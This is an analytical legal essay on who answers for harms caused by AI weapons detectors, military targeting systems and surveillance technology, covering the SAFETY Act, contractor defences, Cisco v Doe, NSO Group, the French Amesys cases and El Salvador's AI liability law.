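The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved several AI products that look for weapons. Its *Approved Technologies* list includes Omnilert Gun Detect, which searches camera footage for firearms and sends possible matches to trained people for checking. That approval runs from March 2025 to March 2030. DHS approved Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons detector, in March 2022 and a Qylur machine that scans bags with AI in August 2022. In May 2026, it approved Evolv eXpedite, which it says screens bags "without operator interpretation".

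The Department of Homeland Security also protects products that are still being tested. Its *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations* list includes ROC Watch, approved in July 2026, which uses AI to detect faces and firearms.

The companies' announcements mention only Designation, the lower level of approval. *Evolv eXpedite™ Achieves SAFETY Act Designation* (2026) reports Designation for both Evolv products, and Omnilert (2025) describes its own as "full" Designation. If they have only Designation, they get the liability cap but not the presumed contractor defence. Sellers also advertise approval as a benefit to customers. ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, told Urgent Communications that its approval limits the liability of clients such as schools after a terrorist act (*ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*).

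On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's system flagged his empty Doritos bag as a possible gun. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal, who had not seen the cancellation, contacted the school's police officer. The officer called for help, and police arrived with guns drawn, made the boy kneel, and handcuffed and searched him. Omnilert said its process had worked as intended.

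The SAFETY Act did not limit his right to sue, because nobody had attacked the school. He could sue Omnilert for negligence or defective design, ask for punitive damages and demand the company's test records. His main difficulty would be proving causation, since the company could argue that the principal and the police had turned a cancelled alert into an armed response. He could also sue the officers over their use of force, although US law protects police from damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

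If the same system missed a real gun, the Act might apply. Its definition of terrorism does not mention a political motive. It requires an unlawful act that causes harm in the United States (or to certain American aircraft and ships) and involves weapons or methods intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. A school shooting could meet that definition, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to determine that it did, so families might not know for months which rules governed their claims.

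MGM Resorts tried to use the Act after a gunman fired on a Las Vegas concert from its hotel in 2017. It sued more than 1,000 victims, seeking a ruling that they had no claim because the concert's security company held Certification. The department had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. MGM agreed to pay up to $800 million in settlements before any court ruled on its argument.

Judged by the six questions, the Act is compatible with human rights standards when it does not affect ordinary claims, as in Maryland. After a terrorist attack, it restricts victims' remedy whenever their losses exceed the cap, and Certification nearly denies them any remedy against the seller. The seller does not have impunity, because regulators and prosecutors keep their powers. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of overstating what its scanners could detect, and the company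 agreed to stop making unsupported claims. Congress had good reason to protect a careful company from ruin after someone else's attack, but that reason does not justify protecting a seller that learns of a flaw and does not disclose it.

### The defences for government contractors

In *Yearsley* (1940), a contractor building dikes on the Missouri River under military orders washed away part of a landowner's property. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for carrying out the government's will if the government had valid authority for the project.

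*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) extended this idea to equipment. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash in training, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The military's contract required it to open outward. The government itself is immune from suits over such design choices, so the Court barred design claims against the manufacturer on three conditions, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) restates:

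1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about the dangers. As Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015) explains, this means dangers that the supplier actually knew about and the government did not.

*Boyle* generally does not protect a manufacturer when the government buys a stock model or when the specifications do not cover the feature that caused the harm. In the Court's example, the government specifies only the cooling capacity of an air conditioner, so the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

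Many AI contracts probably resemble the air conditioner example in Boyle v. United Technologies, in which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not how the unit is built. The military may specify how accurately a system must recognise vehicles without saying what data the company should train it on. If the company then leaves out images of civilian trucks, the government did not choose that defect. The government contractor defence would be stronger if military engineers had examined the finished model, seen its error rates and approved that exact version.

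A further rule protected contractors working in combat. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some wrongs, but not for the combatant activities of its forces in wartime. The Act does not cover contractors, but some federal appeals courts blocked suits against contractors that worked as part of combat activities under military command. The federal appeals court in Washington used this reasoning in 2009 to reject claims by Iraqis who said that contractors had abused them at Abu Ghraib prison.

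### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the Fluor Corporation, built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and blew himself up, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted him, suffered permanent brain injuries. The Army had known about Nayeb's Taliban past when it cleared him to work there, but its investigators blamed Fluor most. The company was supposed to escort him around the base, but it had left him unsupervised for nearly an hour and let him borrow tools he did not need for his job.

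Lower courts rejected Hencely's negligence suit because it arose from combat. On 22 April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them 6–3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a state-law claim conflicts with federal interests only when it challenges conduct or decisions that can fairly be attributed to the military, and that the location of an injury in a war zone does not by itself displace state law. Fluor had allegedly violated its instructions, so holding it liable would not conflict with any military decision.

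The ruling ended the automatic bar on suits over contractors' unauthorised conduct in combat. It did not change *Boyle*'s three conditions, and a contractor that did exactly what the military ordered can still raise a defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* explains that the justices sent the case back for further proceedings without finding Fluor negligent. Congress could restore the wider immunity by statute.

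Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the trial would draw a jury into military decisions. Fluor plans to blame the Army for letting Nayeb onto the base, and may demand sensitive documents and question commanders to do so. Secrecy is a real problem for cases about AI weapons, because test results may be secret and the government can ask a judge to keep state secrets out of a case. But a judge can deal with secrets as they arise, whereas the lower courts' rule ended the case even though the military had found the contractor at fault.

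*GEO Group v. Menocal* concerned whether a contractor can appeal immediately when a court rejects its *Yearsley* defence. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, for the federal government. According to Litigation Conferences' *SCOTUS Rejects Contractor Immunity Sought by Prison Company*, former detainees say GEO made them clean without pay under threat of punishments such as solitary confinement, and paid others $1 a day for essential work. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* puts the two groups at about 60,000 people. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the trial judge rejected GEO's defence in 2022 because immigration officials had neither directed nor required these policies. GEO tried to appeal at once.

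In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* that a contractor denied protection under *Yearsley* must wait for a final judgment before it can appeal. *Yearsley* gives "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit", Justice Elena Kagan wrote, as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*. The US government supported the detainees who sued GEO, as FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* notes. The Court returned the case to the lower courts.

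The decision matters to victims because a contractor can no longer use an early appeal to delay handing over evidence. In this case, the appeal had already taken more than three years. The decision did not change which conduct *Yearsley* protects, and a trial judge can still accept the defence before trial.

Neither ruling is likely to help someone suing the seller of a certified anti-terrorism product. The Department of Homeland Security maintains that the SAFETY Act adopted the contractor defence as it stood in 2002, so later court decisions would not narrow the Act's version of the defence. All of these defences concern approval or instructions from the US government. Claims over surveillance systems sold to foreign governments depend on other law.

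### Would anyone answer for an autonomous weapon?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that these weapons would leave an accountability gap. *Killer Robots Accountability Gap* (2015), the announcement accompanying the report, warned that programmers, manufacturers and military personnel "could all escape liability" for unlawful deaths.

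The two organisations developed the argument in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). Human Rights Watch accepts that people who build or use such a weapon with a clear intent to kill unlawfully could probably be convicted. Its main concern is a killing that nobody intended or foresaw. Punishing the machine would be pointless, and command responsibility is hard to apply to its operator. That rule makes superiors answerable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The operator of an autonomous weapon often could not predict what it would do, and so could not prevent it, and could not punish the weapon afterwards.

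*Mind the Gap* relied heavily on American contractor defences in its discussion of manufacturers. It treated companies as immune when they followed government specifications without deceiving the military, and for wartime acts. The first claim still holds, but the second is too broad after *Hencely*. *Mind the Gap* also pointed out that a victim in a distant country would struggle to pay for an American lawsuit and prove that a complex weapon was defective.

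Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, argued in a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons that a person still decides to use the weapon and can be held responsible for that decision. This avoids the difficulty with command responsibility, because the officer's own act is the crime. If she releases a weapon into a crowded market knowing that it cannot distinguish fighters from shoppers, she has launched an unlawful attack even if she cannot predict whom it will kill. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. American military law also punishes negligent dereliction of duty and killing through culpable negligence, so prosecutors do not always have to prove intent.

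Under a 1907 treaty that binds the United States, a country must pay compensation when its armed forces violate the laws of war, even if no individual soldier is guilty of a crime. Victims generally cannot enforce this duty themselves and need their own government to take up the claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed strengthening this kind of liability for autonomous weapons, because she thinks that often no one will be criminally liable for what these weapons do.

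These replies leave a smaller gap than the one Human Rights Watch describes. Part of that gap is not impunity, because there may be no guilty person to find if the engineers tested properly, the commander took every sensible precaution and the weapon still made an unforeseeable mistake. But only an investigation can establish that, and a military that inspects its own secret system may conclude too easily that the error was unforeseeable.

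Accountability is also weak when people choose the targets. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the crew and analysts mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The Pentagon acknowledged the mistake and punished nobody. Autonomous weapons could make this worse by giving everyone involved another reason to say the decision was not really theirs.

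### A civilian with a walking cane

Many military AI systems only recommend targets, and a person approves them. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes military use of AI as global and already evident in armed conflicts. Suppose an American unit fighting overseas uses a system that searches drone video for armed men. The system marks a civilian on a road as carrying a rifle, when he is carrying a metal cane. An operator approves the strike after ten seconds, and a missile kills him.

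Human Rights Watch warns that a system might mistake a cane for a gun. It also cites a researcher's test of a model that would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that the chair would move forward. Training the model on more data only increased its confidence.

The operator probably committed no crime if she followed her instructions and had no reason to doubt the system. If the video plainly showed a man leaning on a cane, military prosecutors could consider a charge, or her superiors could discipline her. The man's widow could not realistically sue her. In 1804 the Supreme Court made a naval captain pay for seizing a Danish ship under unlawful orders, but since 1988 federal law has made the government the defendant instead of the employee in most such suits. The government then relies on its immunity for combat.

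Her commander chose to use the system and decided how long operators would have to check its suggestions. If he had received reports that it confused canes with rifles, he could face charges for failing to act on them. If the supplier had hidden the problem and no earlier errors were known, he would have a good defence.

The United States would be responsible under international law if the strike broke the laws of war. An honest and reasonable mistake does not necessarily break them, so the government may owe the widow nothing. It could still offer her a voluntary payment. Congress has authorised up to $3 million a year for these payments, but the Pentagon made none in 2020.

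The widow's claim against the supplier would depend on what the Army knew and what it had asked for:

- **The Army approved the flaw.** Its engineers saw that the system took 4 per cent of canes for rifles and accepted that version. *Boyle* would probably bar a claim over the design.
- **The contract left the matter open.** The Army asked for a system that finds armed men, and the company never tested it on people with canes. This is the air conditioner again, so *Boyle* should not protect the company.
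- **The company hid the flaw.** Its own tests revealed the problem and it did not tell the Army. It would fail *Boyle*'s third condition, and prosecutors could investigate it for defrauding the government.

Even in the last two versions, the supplier would argue that the operator's approval made the strike the military's own decision, and *Hencely* leaves room for this argument. Claimants would also face a discouraging precedent from 1992, when a federal appeals court rejected lawsuits by families of people killed on an Iranian airliner. The US cruiser *Vincennes* had mistaken the plane for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The court dismissed the claims against both the government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis air defence system, reasoning that nobody owes a duty of care to the people against whom the military directs force. In 1996 the United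 States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without accepting legal liability.

*Hencely* gives the widow a better answer to the *Vincennes* decision, though it did not overrule that decision. She can argue that her claim is about how the company trained and tested its software, and that the Army neither ordered nor authorised those practices. A court should accept that argument if the company concealed a known flaw, because the operator then approved the strike based on false information. It is harder to predict what a court would do if the company had only been careless.

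On the first of the six questions, the harm is a death, and possibly discrimination against a disabled man. The military can still prosecute or discipline the operator and commander, while the supplier may face a civil suit, a fraud charge or a ban on government contracts. Establishing the facts is a much greater problem. The Army can demand the company's records, but it has an interest in the result, and the widow may never see what it finds. She has no secure right to reparation from anyone.

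Protecting battlefield decisions from lawsuits is a legitimate aim that can justify *Boyle* when the government knowingly chose the design, but not when the military knew nothing about a supplier's negligence. The Kabul and *Vincennes* cases give little reason to expect a prosecution or a successful suit. This restricts victims' access to a remedy, and comes close to denying it to a widow who cannot afford an American lawyer. If courts treated every decision by a supplier as part of combat and the government never investigated suppliers, they would have impunity.

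## Surveillance technology sold to governments: Cisco v Doe

In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that victims of torture by a foreign government cannot sue an American company for helping that government under either of the two federal statutes on which such victims had relied. A company accused of such help therefore has less need of the special defence that suppliers to the US armed forces often need to defeat a victim's claim. The defendant in the case was Cisco Systems, a Californian maker of networking equipment, and the plaintiffs were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. They sued in 2011. Fifteen years later the courts are still deciding whether they may sue at all, and no court has tested their evidence at trial.

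### What the plaintiffs allege

Justice Sonia Sotomayor summarised the complaint in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). China outlawed Falun Gong organisations in 1999 and began a violent crackdown. The Communist Party wanted a nationwide system to find believers through their internet use, but Chinese engineers did not know how to build one, so the Party invited proposals from American companies. It chose Cisco to submit designs in 2001 and later gave the company contracts for the system, called the Golden Shield. Cisco's engineers in San Jose allegedly built features that recognised patterns of Falun Gong activity online and identified the people behind them. Cisco later added video surveillance, which was combined with facial recognition and became a main way of finding believers at protests or worship.

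The Human Rights Law Foundation's *Current Cases*, a case history by lawyers for the plaintiffs, describes a design with two platforms, one for ordinary crime and one for the "Maintenance of Social Stability". The second platform had systems aimed at Tibetans, Uyghurs, human rights lawyers and, most prominently, Falun Gong.

The plaintiffs say that officers used this information while torturing them. According to their brief, quoted in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026), officers beat one woman with an electric baton in sessions where they referred to data from the Golden Shield. They poured ice water on a man and brought up his emails and a website he had created anonymously. They threatened another man's wife and questioned him about her messages to fellow believers. According to the digital rights group EFF, the thirteen plaintiffs also allege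 that at least one family member died from a beating in detention.

To show what Cisco knew, the plaintiffs cite brochures from Chinese trade shows that presented its products as useful for the *douzheng* (violent struggle) against Falun Gong, and internal files that referred to believers as "viruses". Cisco denies the central allegation, saying it sold only off-the-shelf equipment, followed US export rules and customised nothing. Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who supported the plaintiffs, accepts in the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cisco's Real Stakes* (2026) that such sales probably would not make Cisco legally responsible. The dispute is therefore largely about what the engineers designed, and the best evidence of that would be in Cisco's own files.

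Journalists have seen some of those files. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) reports that a 2008 Cisco presentation claimed its products could identify over 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web. Documents leaked that year quoted a Chinese official who called the movement an "evil cult". The quotation suggests that Cisco knew what its customer wanted, but it does not prove that the company agreed with him. The presentation and the leaked documents also do not establish what Cisco built.

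### The two statutes

The Alien Tort Statute, which Congress passed in 1789, lets federal courts hear a foreigner's suit over a tort (a civil wrong) that violates international law. It does not specify who can sue or for what, so to win, a plaintiff also needs a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles her to bring the claim.

The statute was almost unused until 1980, when an appeals court allowed a suit over a killing by torture in Paraguay. In *Sosa* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges could themselves recognise causes of action for violations that international law defines clearly and nearly every country condemns, if doing so was prudent. It then narrowed the statute three times. Foreign companies could no longer be sued under it, and plaintiffs had to show substantial conduct inside the United States. Cisco could still be sued because it was American and had allegedly designed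 the system in California.

The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 creates a cause of action that US citizens can use too. It covers anyone who, acting under the authority of a foreign state, "subjects" another person to torture or unlawful killing. The Act allows suits only against individuals, so the one American plaintiff, Charles Lee, used it to sue two Cisco executives.

The plaintiffs accused Cisco of aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a wrong. They do not claim that its own staff tortured anyone. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied a test from international law, under which the helper must know that it is assisting the crime and its help must have a substantial effect. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2014, and the appeals court revived most of it in 2023. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows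 Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed* attributes the delay of nearly a decade partly to waiting for Supreme Court rulings in other cases.

### Barrett's opinion and Sotomayor's dissent

On 23 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that courts may not create new causes of action under the Alien Tort Statute. Because this ruled out claims for the underlying violations, it also ruled out claims for aiding them. The Court also held, 8–1, that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting.

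Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave two main reasons for the first holding. First, cases under the 1789 statute almost always affect foreign policy, because even a suit against an American company requires a judge to examine what a foreign government did. Second, Congress should decide who may sue, because it is better placed to weigh the drawbacks of new liability and the Constitution specifically empowers it to punish offences against international law. In recent decades the Court has held that judges must not create a claim if there is even one sound reason to think Congress might object. Barrett concluded that such a reason always exists in suits over international law, so the set of new claims judges may create is "a null set". She added that Congress had already provided a remedy in the torture statute, and that the Supreme Court had never created a claim under *Sosa*.

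Her reading of the torture statute rests on the word "subjects". She wrote that this means causing someone to undergo torture, whereas aiding and abetting includes help from people several steps away from the torturer. Congress can write "aids and abets" into a statute when it wants to cover such help.

Sotomayor answered the constitutional argument with history. In the 1790s, Thomas Jefferson and two attorneys general thought that foreigners could sue under the statute over abducted slaves and a plundered colony, although Congress had written no specific claim for either. Barrett left in place three claims that the statute does not spell out: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Sotomayor asked why judges could hear those claims but not claims of torture or genocide. She also thought the Court had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it, even though Congress could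 have changed the law at any time in 22 years and had not.

Sotomayor wanted judges to consider foreign policy concerns case by case. Both parties in Washington had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years. China was not a defendant and had filed no objection, though it had objected to an earlier suit. The Philippines once urged an American court to hear claims against its former dictator. The statute had not flooded the courts either. A study counted 300 suits by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. Sotomayor also wrote that, under the torture statute, a company that equips a torture chamber has "subjected" the victims to torture. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined her on the older law but agreed with Barrett on the torture statute.

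Sotomayor has the better argument on foreign policy, because a judge can dismiss a diplomatically dangerous case without barring all the others. Barrett's view that Congress should decide who may sue is consistent with the Court's other recent decisions, and her reading of "subjects" is more natural. But she treats the torture statute as an alternative remedy that makes judge-made claims unnecessary, yet reads it in a way that gives these plaintiffs no remedy. When the European Court of Human Rights accepted an immunity in *Waite and Kennedy*, it asked whether the claimants could reasonably use the alternative.

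### No immunity statute, but a similar effect

Congress passed no law to protect Cisco, and the Court did not describe the company as immune. In the European court's terms, victims lack a right to sue rather than being barred from suing. But under these two statutes, they have no claim for a surveillance company's help regardless of what it knew, even if it designed a system expressly to find people to torture. By contrast, even the gun makers' statute lets people sue a manufacturer that knowingly broke a law on gun sales.

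The ruling has also undone a jury's verdict. According to the Center for Constitutional Rights, a jury found in November 2024 that CACI, a contractor that supplied interrogators to the US military, had conspired to torture prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026 but overturned it after *Cisco*. Three men lost awards totalling $42 million, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). They did not lose because their facts were weak, since the jury had found for them after hearing the evidence and the defence.

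An immunity statute would normally block claims under state law as well, which the ruling did not do.

### What remains

State injury law offers the plaintiffs their best chance. They also sued for assault, battery and false imprisonment, and the trial judge set those claims aside in 2014 without deciding them. The plaintiffs now argue that the 1789 statute still lets a federal court hear those claims, because they are foreigners suing over torts that violate international law. Cisco replies that they raised this too late and that the Constitution does not allow it. Both sides filed briefs on 2 September 2026, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026). Its author joined a brief for the plaintiffs and finds their reading of the text obvious.

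If the plaintiffs lose, they would have to sue in California state court. California law makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's tort, and it allows ten years to file assault claims based on torture. But a judge might decide that Chinese law governs what happened in China, or that a state court should not interfere in foreign affairs.

American courts can also apply foreign law. Just Security's *Seeking Justice the Day After SCOTUS Killed the Alien Tort Statute* reports that juries recently awarded $38 million against the fruit company Chiquita under Colombian law and $20 million against the bank BNP Paribas under Swiss law. Both companies are appealing. This route would help Falun Gong members only if some law other than China's applied. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting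 Human Rights Abuses* notes that a federal trafficking statute expressly covers aiding and abetting. The statute might cover a company that helped impose forced labour, but not one that helped only with torture.

Export controls are better at preventing harm than at holding companies accountable. Congress restricted sales of police equipment to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, but the rules did not cover most ordinary networking gear. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which backed Cisco, stresses that Commerce Department regulations permitted its sales. A company that exports without a required licence can face heavy fines, and its managers can go to prison. If no licence was required, export controls impose no penalty. Victims get no money in either case. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring licences to export some facial recognition systems.

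Criminal law, as written, is stronger. Torture abroad is a federal crime, and anyone who aids a federal crime can be punished as if they had committed it. There is no time limit on charges if serious injury was a foreseeable risk. But victims cannot make prosecutors bring charges. Prosecutors have used the torture law only a handful of times since 1994 and never against a surveillance company, so it is untested whether these laws cover an engineer who helped from an office in California.

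A foreign court is mostly useful against companies based in the court's own country. Canada's Supreme Court let a human rights suit against a Canadian mining company proceed in 2020. Swedish judges are expected to rule by the end of 2026 on whether the oil company Lundin aided war crimes in Sudan. Batt (2026) warns in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* that a foreign court may lack jurisdiction over an American company and that evidence will be harder to obtain from abroad.

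Congress could fix the problem by adding companies and the words "aids or abets" to the torture statute. Members of both parties filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, so the idea has some support. But a 2022 Senate bill to extend the 1789 statute's reach abroad never passed, and Batt sees little sign that Congress will act now.

### NSO Group and the French cases

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over a phone. WhatsApp sued NSO in California in 2019 for using the messaging service to attack about 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2021 because a private company is not a foreign state or one of its agencies, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2023.

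Defeating NSO's immunity defence helped WhatsApp because it already had a claim under the federal hacking law, which expressly lets the owner of a computer system sue an intruder. A judge found NSO liable in December 2024, after criticising it for withholding its source code. In May 2025 a jury awarded about $168 million, nearly all of it in punitive damages. That October the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. NSO appealed.

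The people whose phones NSO's customers attacked have had less success in court. The widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi lost her case because the court in Virginia had no jurisdiction over the company. In 2024 a court dismissed a case brought by journalists at the Salvadoran news site El Faro, but an appeals court revived it in July 2025. WhatsApp's suit did lead to an inquiry, which included a court exhibit showing 1,223 targets in 51 countries, but any damages belong to WhatsApp.

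France has used criminal law. In 2007 the French company Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic. Human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011, and Libyans later told investigators that interrogators had confronted them with their own messages. Prosecutors opposed an investigation, but French law lets victims and some organisations ask a judge to open one anyway, and judges allowed it in 2013. A related firm, Nexa Technologies, sold a similar system to Egypt in 2014.

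In 2021 investigating judges charged both companies and several executives with complicity in torture in Libya, and with complicity in torture and enforced disappearance in Egypt. In late 2022 an appeals court upheld the Libyan charges but cancelled the Egyptian ones, leaving the suspects in the Egyptian case with an intermediate status that still allowed judges to question them. Nobody had stood trial by then, eleven years after the first complaint.

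The French investigation has been almost as slow as the American lawsuit, but it has examined the sale itself. The judges who have worked on it can seize documents and question executives, and victims who join the proceedings can see the file, whereas the plaintiffs in *Cisco* have never had anything equivalent.

### Sellers of facial recognition and other AI surveillance

Batt argues that American technology companies had been unusually exposed to the 1789 statute because their staff can support persecution abroad from Silicon Valley, which met the requirement of conduct in the United States. That exposure has ended. The torture statute may have mattered more to individual executives, who could have owed damages personally for contracts they approved, but Batt thinks it is now probably useless against them.

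Suppose one American company sells a foreign police force a standard face-matching program, and another trains a model to pick out members of a banned church. EFF's brief in *Cisco* drew this kind of distinction between general-purpose equipment and tools built for abuse. Until June 2026, only the second company faced much legal risk under the 1789 statute, so its lawyers had a reason to ask what the model was for. The two companies now face the same risk under that statute.

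The ruling's effect on what companies sell is hard to predict. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* says the ruling removes a potential deterrent, but also notes that the 1789 statute never drove much litigation. Only 52 suits succeeded in more than two centuries, so the chance of losing one was small, though some defendants paid large settlements. Export rules, investors and the fear of bad publicity probably influence more sales than the statute did, but they give victims no way to demand an explanation.

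Koh warned before the ruling that a broad exemption could make the United States "a safe harbor for digital abusers" and might lead companies to think they could help their own government commit abuses without consequences. He cited Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that immigration officers had used more than 100,000 times, according to a complaint by Illinois and Chicago. The gap in legal remedies is widest for people abroad, because people harmed in the United States have other claims, including under the Constitution and state law, although a supplier may raise the contractor defences.

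### The six questions

The alleged harms, which include torture, killing and imprisonment for religious belief, are the gravest of any case considered here. The officers responsible are beyond legal reach, because China has no interest in prosecuting them and foreign governments are generally immune in American courts. For most victims, a claim against the supplier was the only realistic way to hold anyone accountable.

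Cisco has impunity in the strict sense only if there is no legal way to hold it accountable. Export regulators have no case if Cisco's sales complied with their rules. Prosecutors could in theory use the torture law but have never done so against a seller. The remaining route is the civil claims for assault, battery and false imprisonment, which are still before the Ninth Circuit.

No court has established the facts, and reporters have uncovered more of Cisco's documents than any judge has ordered it to produce. The plaintiffs have received no reparation. Respect for Congress and caution in foreign affairs are legitimate aims, but they do not justify leaving victims without a remedy against a company that knowingly helped torturers, especially when judges could have dismissed individual cases that threatened diplomacy.

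The United States has ratified the UN Convention against Torture, but it declared that it would guarantee a right to damages only for torture in territory under its jurisdiction. It placed no such limit on its duty to make complicity in torture a crime. Its obligation is therefore clearest for criminal proceedings, which prosecutors have never brought against a company like Cisco.

The victims have been denied a remedy, but Cisco does not yet have impunity, because one civil route remains open. If the federal and California courts refuse to hear the remaining claims, the only route left will be a criminal prosecution, which no victim can start and which would rest on an untested theory of liability. Accountability would then be impossible in fact, and Cisco would have impunity. A California judge could prevent that by letting the assault claims proceed and ordering Cisco to produce its design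 records, whatever the jury later decided.

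## El Salvador's law exempting registered AI developers

The Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025), or Decree 234, contains exemptions specifically for AI developers. The legislature passed it on 26 February 2025, twenty days after the economy minister submitted the bill. The law created the National Artificial Intelligence Agency (ANIA), which works under the presidency. ANIA promotes and supervises the industry and keeps a national register, which companies must be on to get the exemptions.

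In July 2025, Decree 363 rewrote the articles on the status, budget and director of the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ANIA) but did not change Article 19, which contains the exemptions. The detailed rules are in ANIA's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025), also known as Resolution 0001/2025. They took effect on 2 September 2025, according to PwC's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología* (2025).

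### Article 19, clause by clause

Article 19 covers anyone who is on the register and complies with whatever technical rules apply to them. It has five clauses:

- Clause (a) tells the authorities to avoid court orders that limit the use of publicly accessible data for research or machine learning, if that use respects privacy and intellectual property law.
- Clause (b) removes all liability for research, experiments and sandbox tests (trials in an isolated environment), even for errors and unwanted consequences. It does not apply if the developer deploys the system commercially or directly interferes with its users' rights.
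- Clause (c) removes all liability of developers and operators for the direct or indirect consequences of third parties' misuse of their tools. They must demonstrate reasonable efforts to meet the established standards of security, ethics and operation.
- Clause (d) removes liability for the use of exported AI technology outside Salvadoran jurisdiction, if the exporter complied with El Salvador's export laws and the relevant international agreements.
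- Clause (e) restricts licence terms that would limit innovation or competition, and has little to do with injured people.

Published summaries disagree about clauses (c) and (d). Benítez Nassar, in *El Salvador will promote Artificial Intelligence with a new law*, lists misuse by third parties and use outside El Salvador as two exemptions. Ravia and Hammer (2025), in *El Salvador Is the First Latin American Country to Regulate AI*, describe a single exemption for misuse by third parties outside the country. Under that reading, developers could still be liable for third-party misuse within El Salvador. The Spanish text supports Benítez Nassar's summary, though it omits the conditions.

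Clause (d) is also broader than the exemption that Ravia and Hammer describe, because it requires neither misuse by the user nor reasonable efforts by the developer. Suppose a registered Salvadoran company exports the triage system, and a Honduran hospital uses it as instructed. If the system misses a stroke and the company followed the export and technical rules, the clause as worded protects the company even if it had found the flaw in its own tests.

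*El Salvador Unveils New Law to Shape AI Development* (El Salvador in English, 2025) reported that the bill would exempt registered companies from liability for unintended consequences or errors in AI outputs. The final law is narrower because clause (b) excuses errors only in research and testing. A patient in San Salvador whom the system wrongly sends home can still sue the developer under ordinary law. But if the hospital ignored the instructions, the developer could call that misuse and rely on clause (c). Neither the law nor ANIA's rules define misuse.

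Clause (b) also leaves a gap. It withholds protection from experiments that interfere with the rights of users, but not from those that interfere with the rights of other people, such as a pedestrian hit by an experimental delivery robot. ANIA's rules for its own supervised sandbox are stricter, protecting participants only if they act in good faith and take reasonable steps to reduce risk.

### Who checks the conditions

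ANIA's director decides who joins the register. Registering for the safeguards is voluntary, but operators must register if their systems decide certain matters, such as medical treatment, credit or hiring. Companies that use AI commercially, or to decide who gets a right or service, must also tell people when AI made or drove a decision, explain how it was reached, and let them contest it before a competent human. The law makes meeting these duties a condition of every safeguard.

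The rules define reasonable efforts as proportionate and "commercially viable" measures that a prudent company in the industry would take, given its size, its resources and the state of the technology. This is close to the ordinary test for negligence. The words "commercially viable" could make the standard weaker than that test, because a company might argue that it did not have to take a precaution that would have made a dangerous product unprofitable.

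Developers must consider ethical and technical standards in their designs, document known limitations and give operators guidance on safe use. They have no duty to provide continuing support after the initial documentation. A developer that later learns fraudsters favour its product could therefore argue that it had already done enough. The law's ethical principles, which include fairness, transparency and non-discrimination, are too general to settle whether a particular safeguard was adequate.

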